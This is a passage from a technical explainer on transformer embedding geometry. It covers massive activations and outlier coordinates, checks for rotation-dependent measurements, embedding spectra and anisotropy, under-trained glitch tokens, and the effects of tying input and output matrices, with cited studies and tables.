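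According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep their direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to one coordinate of the input to one MLP. When that coordinate passes a threshold, the MLP writes the massive activation, and the residual connection carries it to later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that without residual connections, massive activations still formed in early layers but largely failed to spread.

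A coordinate's number is arbitrary, and the largest coordinates can differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. In a smaller model, the top three were the same on ten unrelated texts. *BERT Busters* (2021) had earlier found a sign of this variability when it retrained a published language model that had two outlier dimensions and the new copy had only one.

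By the end of training, the top three coordinates in Pythia-410m held 99 percent of the sink token's squared length, up from 55 percent at step 16,000. These coordinates are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. An outlier coordinate may therefore have a function even if deleting it alone changes little, because the remaining coordinates can substitute for it.

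McClendon and colleagues also add to the evidence on Adam. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights that write to these coordinates. The raw gradients that oppose this shrinkage are about a hundred times too weak to offset it, but Adam's rescaling makes them strong enough.

Whether models need these outliers is still an open question. Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that they do. He split the stream into a scratch stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream that alone feeds the unembedding. Outliers still formed in the protected stream, which suggests that they aren't just a workaround for using one stream for both purposes. In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream's largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but it was 3.4 times larger at the first token than on average.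 Penalizing writes to the protected stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.7.

This shows that the outlier doesn't come from sharing one stream, but it doesn't show that the model needs the outlier. All of Vemula's models used the same optimiser, so an outlier caused by Adam would reappear in the new stream too. In one of his comparison models, normalising queries and keys reduced the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token, at about the same perplexity, which is evidence that the outlier isn't necessary. Park and colleagues' Muon model provides stronger evidence because it has no massive activations at all, works well, and still has attention sinks. Heads evidently need somewhere to put surplus attention. A huge value in a few coordinates is one way to provide this, and models trained with Adam tend to develop it.

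Outlier coordinates can be useful in models that have them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they favour the prediction of frequent tokens. They can also make the logit lens and related methods give misleading results. Guda describes another kind of special structure, which is organised around the output vector of the predicted token rather than fixed coordinates.

### How to check a measurement

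The following checks need only the weights and a few thousand saved states.

1. Fold the normalisation gains into the matrices that read from the stream. For a LayerNorm model, also remove the mean from everything that writes to it. Confirm that the logits haven't changed.
2. Draw a random rotation Q. Multiply all writers by Q, including biases and any position table, and all readers by Qᵀ. The logits should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the analysis has missed a reader or a writer.
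3. Repeat the measurement on the rotated states. If it changes, it is about the axes, and one should report it with its distribution over many random rotations. A claim such as "this coordinate responds to dates" needs to beat the best of d coordinates in rotated copies.
4. Repeat it with a second inner product, either whitened or based on the matrix that reads the states in question. If the conclusion reverses, state which inner product it requires and why that one suits the question.
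5. Leave out the first token and any other sink, then remove the three largest coordinates together. A cosine that collapses at this point measured the outliers. If the outliers don't lie along the axes, remove the top principal directions instead.
6. Before giving a numbered coordinate a meaning, look at a second training run. Pythia offers several seeds for some sizes. Expect the function to recur under another number, if it recurs at all.

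## Inspect the embedding matrix before any layer acts

An analyst can study W_E in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, without running the model on any text. The analyst first computes the mean embedding, subtracts it from every embedding, takes the singular values of the result, and reduces them to a count of dimensions. The analyst then plots the length of each token's embedding against the token's frequency, lists nearest neighbours, and looks for tokens whose embeddings hardly changed during training.

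It helps to first set aside the columns for tokens that no text can produce, such as the padding entries that round a vocabulary up to a convenient size. They would distort the averages, but they are useful later as known examples of untrained tokens.

### Compute the mean and subtract it

Write e_i for the column of token i. The mean embedding is

μ = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_V) / V

The longer the mean embedding μ is relative to a typical embedding, the larger the component that the embeddings share. Suppose μ has length 1 and each embedding is μ plus an unrelated vector of length 1. Two random tokens' embeddings then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, all of it due to μ.

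This average gives "the" the same weight as a fragment that hardly ever occurs. An average weighted by each token's frequency in ordinary text describes the vectors that the first layer actually receives. If the two averages differ a lot, common and rare tokens occupy different regions.

The mean matters for W_E but not for W_U. Adding one vector v to every row of W_U changes every logit by the same amount, v·N(h_L), which the softmax cancels. Adding v to every embedding changes the first layer's input, and nothing cancels that change.

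### Count the directions in use

Subtracting μ from every column gives the centred matrix. Its singular value decomposition finds d perpendicular directions and a singular value s_i for each. The variance of the embeddings along direction i is λ_i = s_i²/V, and the participation ratio is

PR = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio (PR) equals k. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, the PR is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one of the three directions.

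The three toy embeddings from the earlier sections already have mean zero, and their participation ratio is 1.6. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 lowers the ratio to 1.3, so it calls for the same caution as a cosine.

A single large direction can also dominate the participation ratio. With d = 768, one direction of variance 100 and 767 of variance 1 give a ratio of 70, yet covering 90 percent of the variance takes 682 directions. Reporting both numbers, or plotting the whole spectrum, is safer. Forgetting to subtract the mean creates such a large direction. In the example where μ and each token's own part both have length 1, the ratio is 768 after centring and about 4 before it.

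A high participation ratio doesn't show that the matrix contains much information, because random numbers score highest. A random Gaussian matrix of GPT-2's shape scores about 756. Training starts from such a matrix and can leave much of it in place. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's embedding with its starting value. In a version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output matrices, the average cosine similarity between the input embeddings and their starting values was still 0.87 after 20,000 steps, so roughly three quarters of the squared length lay along the random starting direction. In Pythia-1B, the average had fallen to 0.32 by the end of training.

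Elhage and colleagues based their claim about concentrated embeddings on a spectrum of this kind, which decayed quickly in wide models. They also normalised the embedding and unembedding matrices, joined them and repeated the analysis. Both matrices used some of the resulting directions, but other directions were used by only one, which limits how far the two can share a subspace. They gave no figures for either result. Few spectra have been published for 2025 and 2026 models, so anyone who relies on this concentration in a current model should measure it and compare it with a random matrix of the same shape.

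### Why embeddings crowd together

Anisotropy is usually measured as the average cosine between random pairs of tokens. If every vector is first scaled to length one, the average over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean, so this measure detects only a shared mean. For example, if half the token vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the average cosine is 0 even though all of them lie on one line. The participation ratio of the centred matrix detects the line but ignores a shared mean, so the two measures are best used together.

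Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, reported that the word vectors of trained models crowd into a narrow cone, and traced this to the training loss. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to token k, and let h be the final state after normalisation. One step of gradient descent moves the output vector of the correct token by (1 − p_k) h and that of every other token by −p_k h, both scaled by the learning rate. With four tokens at 25 percent each, the correct one moves by 0.75 h and the other three by −0.25 h, before scaling. A token that is never correct receives only negative updates. Because final states have a component in common, all such tokens drift in the same direction.

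In *Too Much in Common*, Biś and colleagues (2021) accepted that training pushes the embeddings in a shared direction but disputed that it squeezes them into a narrow cone. In their account, nearly all the vectors drift together, and subtracting their mean makes them look evenly spread again. But this centring brings the average cosine close to zero almost by construction, so only the spectrum of the centred vectors can decide between the two accounts.

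The four pushes in the example sum to zero, as they would for any probabilities, so plain gradient descent can't move the mean of the output vectors. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk (2025) argue in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the Adam optimiser breaks this balance. Its rescaling makes the pushes on rare tokens count for more than the opposing pushes on frequent ones. This fits the evidence that Adam also produces outlier coordinates.

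None of these pushes affects an untied input matrix, where a token's vector gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the input. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer that found Pythia, whose matrices are untied, to be less anisotropic than tied models. A shared mean probably explains much of the crowding in tied and output matrices, but there is little reason to expect this in an untied W_E.

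The often-quoted results in Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) mostly describe states inside the network. In GPT-2's last layer, random words had an average cosine similarity close to 1. Such values are little evidence about W_E, and outlier coordinates alone can produce them.

### Compare length with token frequency

One way to inspect the matrix is to plot the length of each embedding against the logarithm of the token's frequency. In an untied model, a token that never occurs gets no gradient, so only weight decay can change its vector. Each step multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With an average η of 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the vector shrinks to about 5 percent of its starting length. Tokens that do occur keep receiving updates that offset the decay.

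This makes embedding length a good proxy for token frequency in some models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) compared input embeddings with training counts for OLMo v1.7 7B and found that an embedding's length tracks its token's count across ten orders of magnitude.

Whether an embedding's length is a useful proxy depends on how the developers implemented weight decay. Land and Bartolo explain that Pythia's training code shrinks only the weights that a step uses, so unseen tokens keep a low but clearly non-zero length. The first OLMo version applied no decay to embeddings, so length is not a useful proxy there. The plot also looks different early in training. After 10,000 training steps of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that nearly all untied input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. Output vectors were already longer for more frequent tokens, up to about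 10,000 occurrences in their sample of English text, but were shorter again for the most common tokens. A short output vector can therefore belong to a very rare token or a very common one.

A rotary model normalises h_0 before the first attention block, so doubling an embedding's length doesn't change that block's input. Length does affect how much the embedding contributes to the residual stream once layers add their outputs to it. If an embedding has shrunk to almost nothing, normalisation still scales it to about full size for the first block, though its direction is mostly left over from random initialisation. The block's output is then added to the original, unscaled embedding and is much larger than it.

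### Read the nearest neighbours

Listing the tokens with the highest cosine similarity to a given token is the quickest way to check that an embedding matrix contains anything meaningful. This works best after subtracting the mean embedding, since a long mean vector raises every cosine. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc et al., 2025) lists "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid" as neighbours of "ashamed" in a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. The method can mislead because neighbours are words that occur in similar contexts, and opposites such as "proud" and "ashamed" often do.

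Every token has a nearest neighbour, even if no other token is close to it. Conti and colleagues replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours and measured the distance between the old and new embeddings, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. The distance was larger for rare tokens than for common ones, and smallest for punctuation marks and numbers. A list of a rare token's neighbours should therefore include their cosines.

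In an untied model, a token's nearest neighbours also depend on whether one uses the input or the output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two matrices and found an overlap of 46 percent in OLMo-1B, 37 percent in Qwen3-8B and 61 percent in Pythia-2.8B.

### Find tokens that training hardly touched

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in training. Researchers first noticed these tokens through their embeddings. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered GPT-2's tokens and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, where they expected to find a typical member. The same few odd strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", and these usually didn't even belong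 to the cluster.

The geometry of high dimensions accounts for this. Suppose a cluster's centre lies 0.5 from the overall mean, and its members are scattered in all directions at a distance of 1 from that centre. A token at the overall mean is nearer to the centre than any member is. Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the odd tokens were among the closest to the mean of the whole vocabulary, after first guessing wrongly that they had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, the 28 closest tokens, excluding 143 padding entries, all lay between 0.062 and 0.064 from the mean.

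They had no good argument for why this happens, but for GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, the training loss suggests one. A token that is never the correct next token moves only with the drift common to all tokens, whereas a frequent token also gains a large component of its own. Averaging over the vocabulary cancels much of these individual components and keeps the drift, so the mean ends up near the tokens that are never correct.

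The same tokens caused strange behaviour. When Rumbelow and Watkins prompted ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". They then ran all 50,257 tokens through a repetition prompt in a GPT-3 model, tested the few thousand that failed on ChatGPT, and were left with 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 led to evasions, unrelated words or insults.

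Land and Bartolo turned this discovery into a method that works across models.

1. Encode and decode every token. Set aside tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from their own text.
2. Rank the rest. In an untied model, rank them by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. In a tied model, average the vectors of some tokens that certainly never occurred, such as the bytes 0xF5 to 0xFF, which valid text in the UTF-8 encoding never contains. Then rank all tokens by their cosine with that average.
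3. Take the top 2 percent and prompt the model to repeat each one. Count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 percent under every prompt.

The ranking for tied models relies on the common drift. Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction is useful because a constant component in the stream can then give very low logits to all the tokens that are never correct at once.

A repetition test on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, not just the top 2 percent, confirmed 191 tokens. Of these, 175 were in the top 2 percent, so the 2 percent limit would have missed 16. Counts for some other models follow.

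| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Pythia has few such tokens because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. GPT-J has more than GPT-2 because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed case in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. In Qwen1.5, more than four fifths of the tested tokens failed, so the 2 percent limit probably left out others. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary but differ fourfold in their number of such tokens, so a list from one model can't be reused for another, even within a family.

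When a tokenizer's training data is public, researchers can sometimes find exactly where a token came from. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that shows how long a Java variable name can be.

Both the ranking and the test can fail. A marker that appears only at the start of a text is thoroughly trained as an input but is never the right output. In the repetition test, the model Jamba gave its start marker a probability of about 10⁻⁸, although the marker's embedding shows clear signs of training. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) catalogues 7,895 tokens that cause anomalous behaviour. It uses clustering in embedding space to find candidates, which requires no assumption about weight decay.

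### Glitch tokens in newer models

The problem persists. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a model that was asked to repeat " Nameeee" and returned an emoji or a mathematical expression instead. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked each model they tested to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail any of the three |
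|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |

These shares are far higher than the 0.1 to 1 percent that Land and Bartolo typically found, but that doesn't mean newer models have more under-trained tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the older method confirmed 0.4 percent of a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo exclude fragments of characters and accept a token if any of several prompts gives it a probability of 1 percent. Tang and colleagues include the fragments and require an exact copy in response to one prompt. The larger Llama model also fails on fewer tokens than the smaller one with the same vocabulary, so the test partly measures general ability. A glitch token is one that a model handles badly, and only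 its embedding or the training counts can show whether too little training is the reason.

### What raw embeddings contain

Groups of tokens with related meanings are the easiest content to find, and the clusters Rumbelow and Watkins obtained barely depended on the algorithm's random starting point. The standard tool for finding anything more specific is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a token from its embedding. If a linear probe succeeds, the property varies along some direction of the embedding space.

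With few training tokens, a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the embeddings. When d = 4,096, it can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 tokens, provided their embeddings are in general position. A probe therefore needs testing on tokens it was not trained on, with variants such as "run" and " running" kept on the same side of the split, and its accuracy needs comparing with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

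Spelling is the most surprising property, because no letters enter the model. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B both repeats and spells about 90 percent of its vocabulary correctly, so its weights must contain the letters of most tokens. Those letters may not be in W_E, since an early MLP could supply them. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) tested embeddings directly in *What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?* Their classifiers could predict whether a token contains a given letter from its vector, and generally did better on embeddings from larger language models.

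They also argue that part of this comes from word class, because certain letters are more common in certain kinds of word. Spelling can likewise confound a test for word class. A probe that picks out English adverbs may be detecting a final "-ly", so a claim that embeddings encode word class should hold for words whose spelling gives no hint of it.

Tang and colleagues' repair method gives another view of what a single vector lacks. They replace a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text and leave the model unchanged. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 87.5 percent of the failures. The model can evidently handle most of these strings, and the trouble lies with the one vector that stands for the whole string. (Splitting a string also makes the spelling task easier, because the pieces expose some of its letters.)

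*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports that the embeddings of number tokens contain periodic components, which repeat at fixed intervals as the number grows. A model trained from random weights learned addition poorly, but starting it with pre-trained token embeddings restored its performance. This causal evidence is stronger than what a probe can give, because it shows that a network can use the structure in the embeddings.

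### Test whether the embeddings form a smooth surface

Many methods assume that data points lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere. Averaging two embeddings, or moving gradually from one to the other, makes most sense if such a surface exists. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this assumption by counting neighbours.

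If points are spread evenly on a plane, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of points inside. In general, the count grows as the radius raised to the power of the dimension, so a plot of log count against log radius has a slope equal to the dimension. On a manifold, the slope stays constant over small radii. Robinson and colleagues also allow a looser structure, the fibre bundle, whose slope may fall as the radius grows. For example, a sheet of cardboard is three-dimensional at distances below its thickness and two-dimensional beyond. A significant change in slope rejects the manifold hypothesis, and a significant increase also rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis.

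| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle (small / large radius) | Median dimension (small / large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The rejections involve only about one token in a thousand, but a single valid rejection rules out a smooth surface through all the tokens. Failing to reject the hypothesis at a token isn't evidence for it. The local dimension also varies widely from token to token. In GPT-2, a quarter of the small-radius estimates are 20 or lower and a quarter are 531 or higher, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "the dimension" of an embedding matrix.

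I̶n̶terpreting the individual rejections is harder.

The slopes are steep, so each estimate rests on a narrow range of radii. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53. At that rate, the count would grow from one token to the entire vocabulary while the radius increased by 23 percent. Llemma's estimates at small radius equal the model's full width at all three quartiles, which looks more like a cap on the estimate than a measurement.

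Uneven density can also bend the curve. If a flat plane has a dense clump of points some distance from a token, the count jumps when the radius reaches the clump, even though every point lies in the plane. The theorem behind the test describes very small radii, where this can't happen, but a vocabulary has too few tokens to get close to that limit. Robinson and colleagues point out that a smooth but sharply curved surface could produce rejections too.

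They suggest that the irregularities are caused by words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb. Many English words fit that description, so checking the idea requires comparing the irregular tokens with those that passed the test. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, which suggests that training matters at least as much as the language.

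Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens produce less stable answers. They derived this from a theorem about generic transformers and did not test it on prompts. A direct test would swap irregular tokens for regular ones of similar frequency and meaning, and measure how much the answers vary. Matching for frequency is essential because many irregular tokens are word fragments, and a rare fragment can make answers less stable because the model has seen too little of it.

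## Check whether input and output share one matrix

In a tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so the model uses the same vector to start the stream when a token is the current one and to compute that token's logit when it is a candidate for the next one. An analyst needs to know whether a model is tied before comparing any state with a token's vector.

The safest check is to compare the two stored matrices entry by entry before folding any gains into W_U, because descriptions of models can be wrong. For example, Nanda lists GPT-Neo as untied in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, whereas Lopardo and colleagues use it as their example of a tied model.

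### Why developers began to tie

Two groups argued for tying in 2016, both using LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) reasoned that interchangeable words should have similar vectors in both matrices, because a network should respond to them similarly as input and give them similar scores as output. Tying cut their large LSTM from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Its perplexity on the training text, which had under a million words, rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the gain came from less overfitting.

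In *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) gave a theoretical argument for tying the two matrices. They trained the network on softened targets, which give some probability to words whose input embeddings resemble that of the correct word. If the softening is strong and the network fits the targets perfectly, its logits equal the dot products of the correct word's embedding with all the embeddings. The output matrix must then have the form W_EᵀA for some d-by-d matrix A. The network can apply A before the output layer, so W_Eᵀ can serve as the output matrix. Tying alone lowered the test perplexity of their large LSTM from 72.6 to 69.0, and adding the softened targets lowered it to 68.5.

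Tying also saves memory, but this matters mainly in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculated how much tying would save in Pythia, which is untied.

| Model | Parameters | Saved by tying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4M | 25.8M | 37% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3M | 38.6M | 24% |
| Pythia-410M | 405.3M | 51.5M | 13% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8M | 103.0M | 10% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,775.2M | 128.8M | 5% |

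### What tying does to the direct path

In a tied model, the direct path W_U W_E becomes W_EᵀW_E, and it gives token b after token a the logit e_b·e_a, where e_a is the embedding of token a. This equals e_a·e_b, the logit of a after b, so the table of logits is symmetric. RMSNorm divides all the logits after a given token by one positive number, which cannot change their order. Its gains turn the product into e_bᵀ diag(g) e_a, which also stays the same when a and b are swapped.

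In the "Barack" and "Obama" example from Elhage and colleagues, a tied direct path can raise the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" only by also raising that of "Barack" after "Obama". Nanda gives a more common case: " The" often follows a full stop, but a full stop hardly ever follows " The". (LayerNorm's offset and GPT-2's position vectors can raise a token's logit regardless of the current token, which helps with frequent tokens but not with word order. LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also break the symmetry slightly if the gains differ.)

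The direct path also favours repetition. When the current token is a, its own logit is e_a·e_a, the squared length of its embedding. The logit of any other token b is e_b·e_a, which is at most the product of the two lengths, so b can have a higher logit than a only if its embedding is longer. If all embeddings have the same length, the top prediction is always the current token. If the lengths differ, following the top prediction leads to a longer embedding at each step until the top prediction is the current token.

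The three-token model from the first section shows the difference. Its untied version cycles from A to B to C and back to A. Here are its logits when the unembedding rows are the embeddings themselves:

| Current token | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| B (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |
| C (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | C |

The model now only repeats its input. No three tied embeddings could restore the cycle, because each embedding in it would have to be longer than the one before.

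Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, had already noticed the problem in word2vec, which learns word vectors without any layers. The word "dog" rarely occurs near another "dog", so a model with one vector v per word would need a low v·v, the squared length of v. Press and Wolf confirmed that tying harms word2vec. On one word-similarity test, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.66 to 0.50. They argued that LSTMs escape the problem because their layers separate the input from the output. But the LSTMs that supplied the early evidence for tying had no direct path carrying the embedding around the layers, as the residual stream does in a transformer.

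In a tied transformer, the layers have to counteract the direct path. Suppose one layer must restore the toy model's original logits. After A it has to write (−2, 1), which changes the state from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). After B it has to write (−1, −1), and after C, (3, 0). The dot products of these writes with the current token's embedding are −2, −1 and −3, so every write removes some of the input. A layer can also get the right prediction without subtracting the input. Adding (0, 5) after A makes B the top token, but the input is then only a small part of the final state.

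### How closely a tied matrix resembles each untied one

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether a tied matrix is more like an input matrix or an output matrix. They compared the tied OLMo-1B of February 2024 with the untied version of July 2024, and the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so the researchers first fitted a rotation or a general linear map from one matrix to the other. They then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors across tokens.

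| Matrices compared | As stored | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: tied and untied output | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: tied and untied input | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo: untied input and output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia output | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia input | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Pythia input and output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

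The tied matrix is closer to the output matrix in both comparisons. Comparing nearest neighbours, which requires no fitted map, gives the same result. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73 percent of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50 percent with the input matrix. For the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B, the overlap is 71 percent with the output matrix and 37 percent with the input matrix. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, it is only 41 and 37 percent, respectively.

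Each of these pairs differs in other ways besides tying. The two OLMo models used different versions of their training dataset. The Qwen3 models differ in size, and their training data is not public. GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on the same dataset but have different tokenizers, so the neighbour comparison was limited to the 36,938 tokens they share. Lopardo and colleagues also had only one training run of each model.

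Press and Wolf's older experiment is better controlled, because they trained tied and untied versions of the same LSTM on the same text. They computed the similarity of every pair of words in each matrix, then correlated these similarities across matrices. In the large LSTM, the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the untied output matrix and 0.45 with the untied input matrix. This matches the tendency in OLMo despite the different architecture, so the OLMo result is unlikely to come only from the change in data.

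### Why the output side dominates

Press and Wolf explained their result by noting that each training example changes every output vector but only the input vectors of the tokens it contains. A tied matrix receives the sum of both updates, so in most steps, most of its vectors change the way output vectors do.

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and measured the gradients its shared matrix received from the input and output sides. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70 percent of the total gradient norm. Untied output matrices also move further from their random starting values than input matrices do. After 50,000 training steps of the untied OLMo-7B, the average cosine with the starting vectors was 0.38 for the output matrix and 0.75 for the input matrix.

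To test whether this imbalance shapes the tied matrix, they trained the tied OLMo-1B again with the input gradients multiplied by five. They then compared this model with the untied one, both at step 10,000.

| Tied model | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both changes are in the predicted direction, which Lopardo and colleagues take as causal evidence for the imbalance, but they are very small. If the output gradients originally had a 70 percent share and the input gradients 30 percent, multiplying the input gradients by five would raise their share to about 68 percent. Yet the shared matrix still resembled the output matrix far more than the input matrix. The relative size of the gradients can therefore explain only part of the resemblance.

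The cosines with the input matrix are also close to chance level. Fitting a rotation and scoring it on the same tokens produces some agreement even between unrelated matrices. For two random matrices with V = 50,000 tokens and width d = 2,048, the expected cosine is about 0.85 √(d/V), or 0.17. In a shorter version of the experiment, the cosines with the input matrix after 1,000 steps were 0.172 with ordinary gradients and 0.173 with input gradients multiplied by two or ten. One reason they were so close to chance is that the untied input matrix had hardly moved from its random start. The fall from 0.384 to 0.369 on the output side is the firmer result.

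The scaled model did not perform better. Its perplexity rose from 35.7 to 36.6, and on other tests some scores rose while others fell.

### Whether tying harms the early layers

Lopardo and colleagues also used the tuned lens, which learns an affine map from each layer's state to the model's final prediction. At the input, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's predictions and the final ones was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and about 7.0 for the untied one. The gap between the two models narrowed in later layers. They conclude that tying forces the first layers to work with vectors made for a different purpose, so those layers contribute less.

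This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. At the input, both lenses receive only the current token, and because they use affine maps, neither is constrained by the symmetry of the direct path. A gap there could mean that the tied matrix is a poorer source of next-token statistics, or that its lens needed more training. Lopardo and colleagues trained both lenses for the same number of steps.

The results for the other models suggest insufficient training. The divergence at the input was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia, 25 for Qwen3-4B and 12 for Qwen3-8B. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 15.6 bits with GPT-Neo's vocabulary, or about 17.2 bits with Qwen3's. A lens can produce roughly that output by ignoring its input, so one that does worse is not fully trained. Lopardo and colleagues say that later layers may make up for any early disadvantage.

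Direct evidence that tying hurts performance is modest. In a 2020 experiment, Chung and colleagues trained multilingual BERT-style models with and without tying. The untied model averaged 62.7 across several tasks, compared with 62.3 for the tied one. The untied model had 269 million parameters in pre-training, compared with 177 million for the tied one, but both had 177 million when adapted to the tasks.

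### Which models tie

Most developers now tie the input and output matrices in small models and untie them in large ones. The table combines the lists in Lopardo and colleagues with those in Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026).

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | |
| Gemma | first version, Gemma 3 | |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
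| OLMo | 1B of February 2024 | 1B of July 2024, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| SmolLM2 | yes | |
| Pythia | | all sizes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | yes |

Models in the same family can differ in whether their input and output share one matrix. A result about the embeddings of Qwen3-4B may therefore not carry over to Qwen3-8B, even though the two have the same tokenizer.

You can't tell whether a model is tied from a token's nearest neighbours. Shravan found that the nearest neighbours of "run" are mostly the same word with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark, in tied and untied models alike. The overall similarity of the input embeddings is a better hint. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) scored dozens of models by computing the cosine between all pairs of input embeddings and adding two standard deviations to the mean cosine. Nearly all models that scored above 0.2 are tied, but some untied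 models also score above 0.2 and some tied models score below it. Scores also vary widely within a family, such as 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.09 for Gemma 2 27B. Guha computed these cosines without subtracting the mean embedding, so a high score is mainly a reason to subtract it.

### Choose the reference vectors to suit the depth

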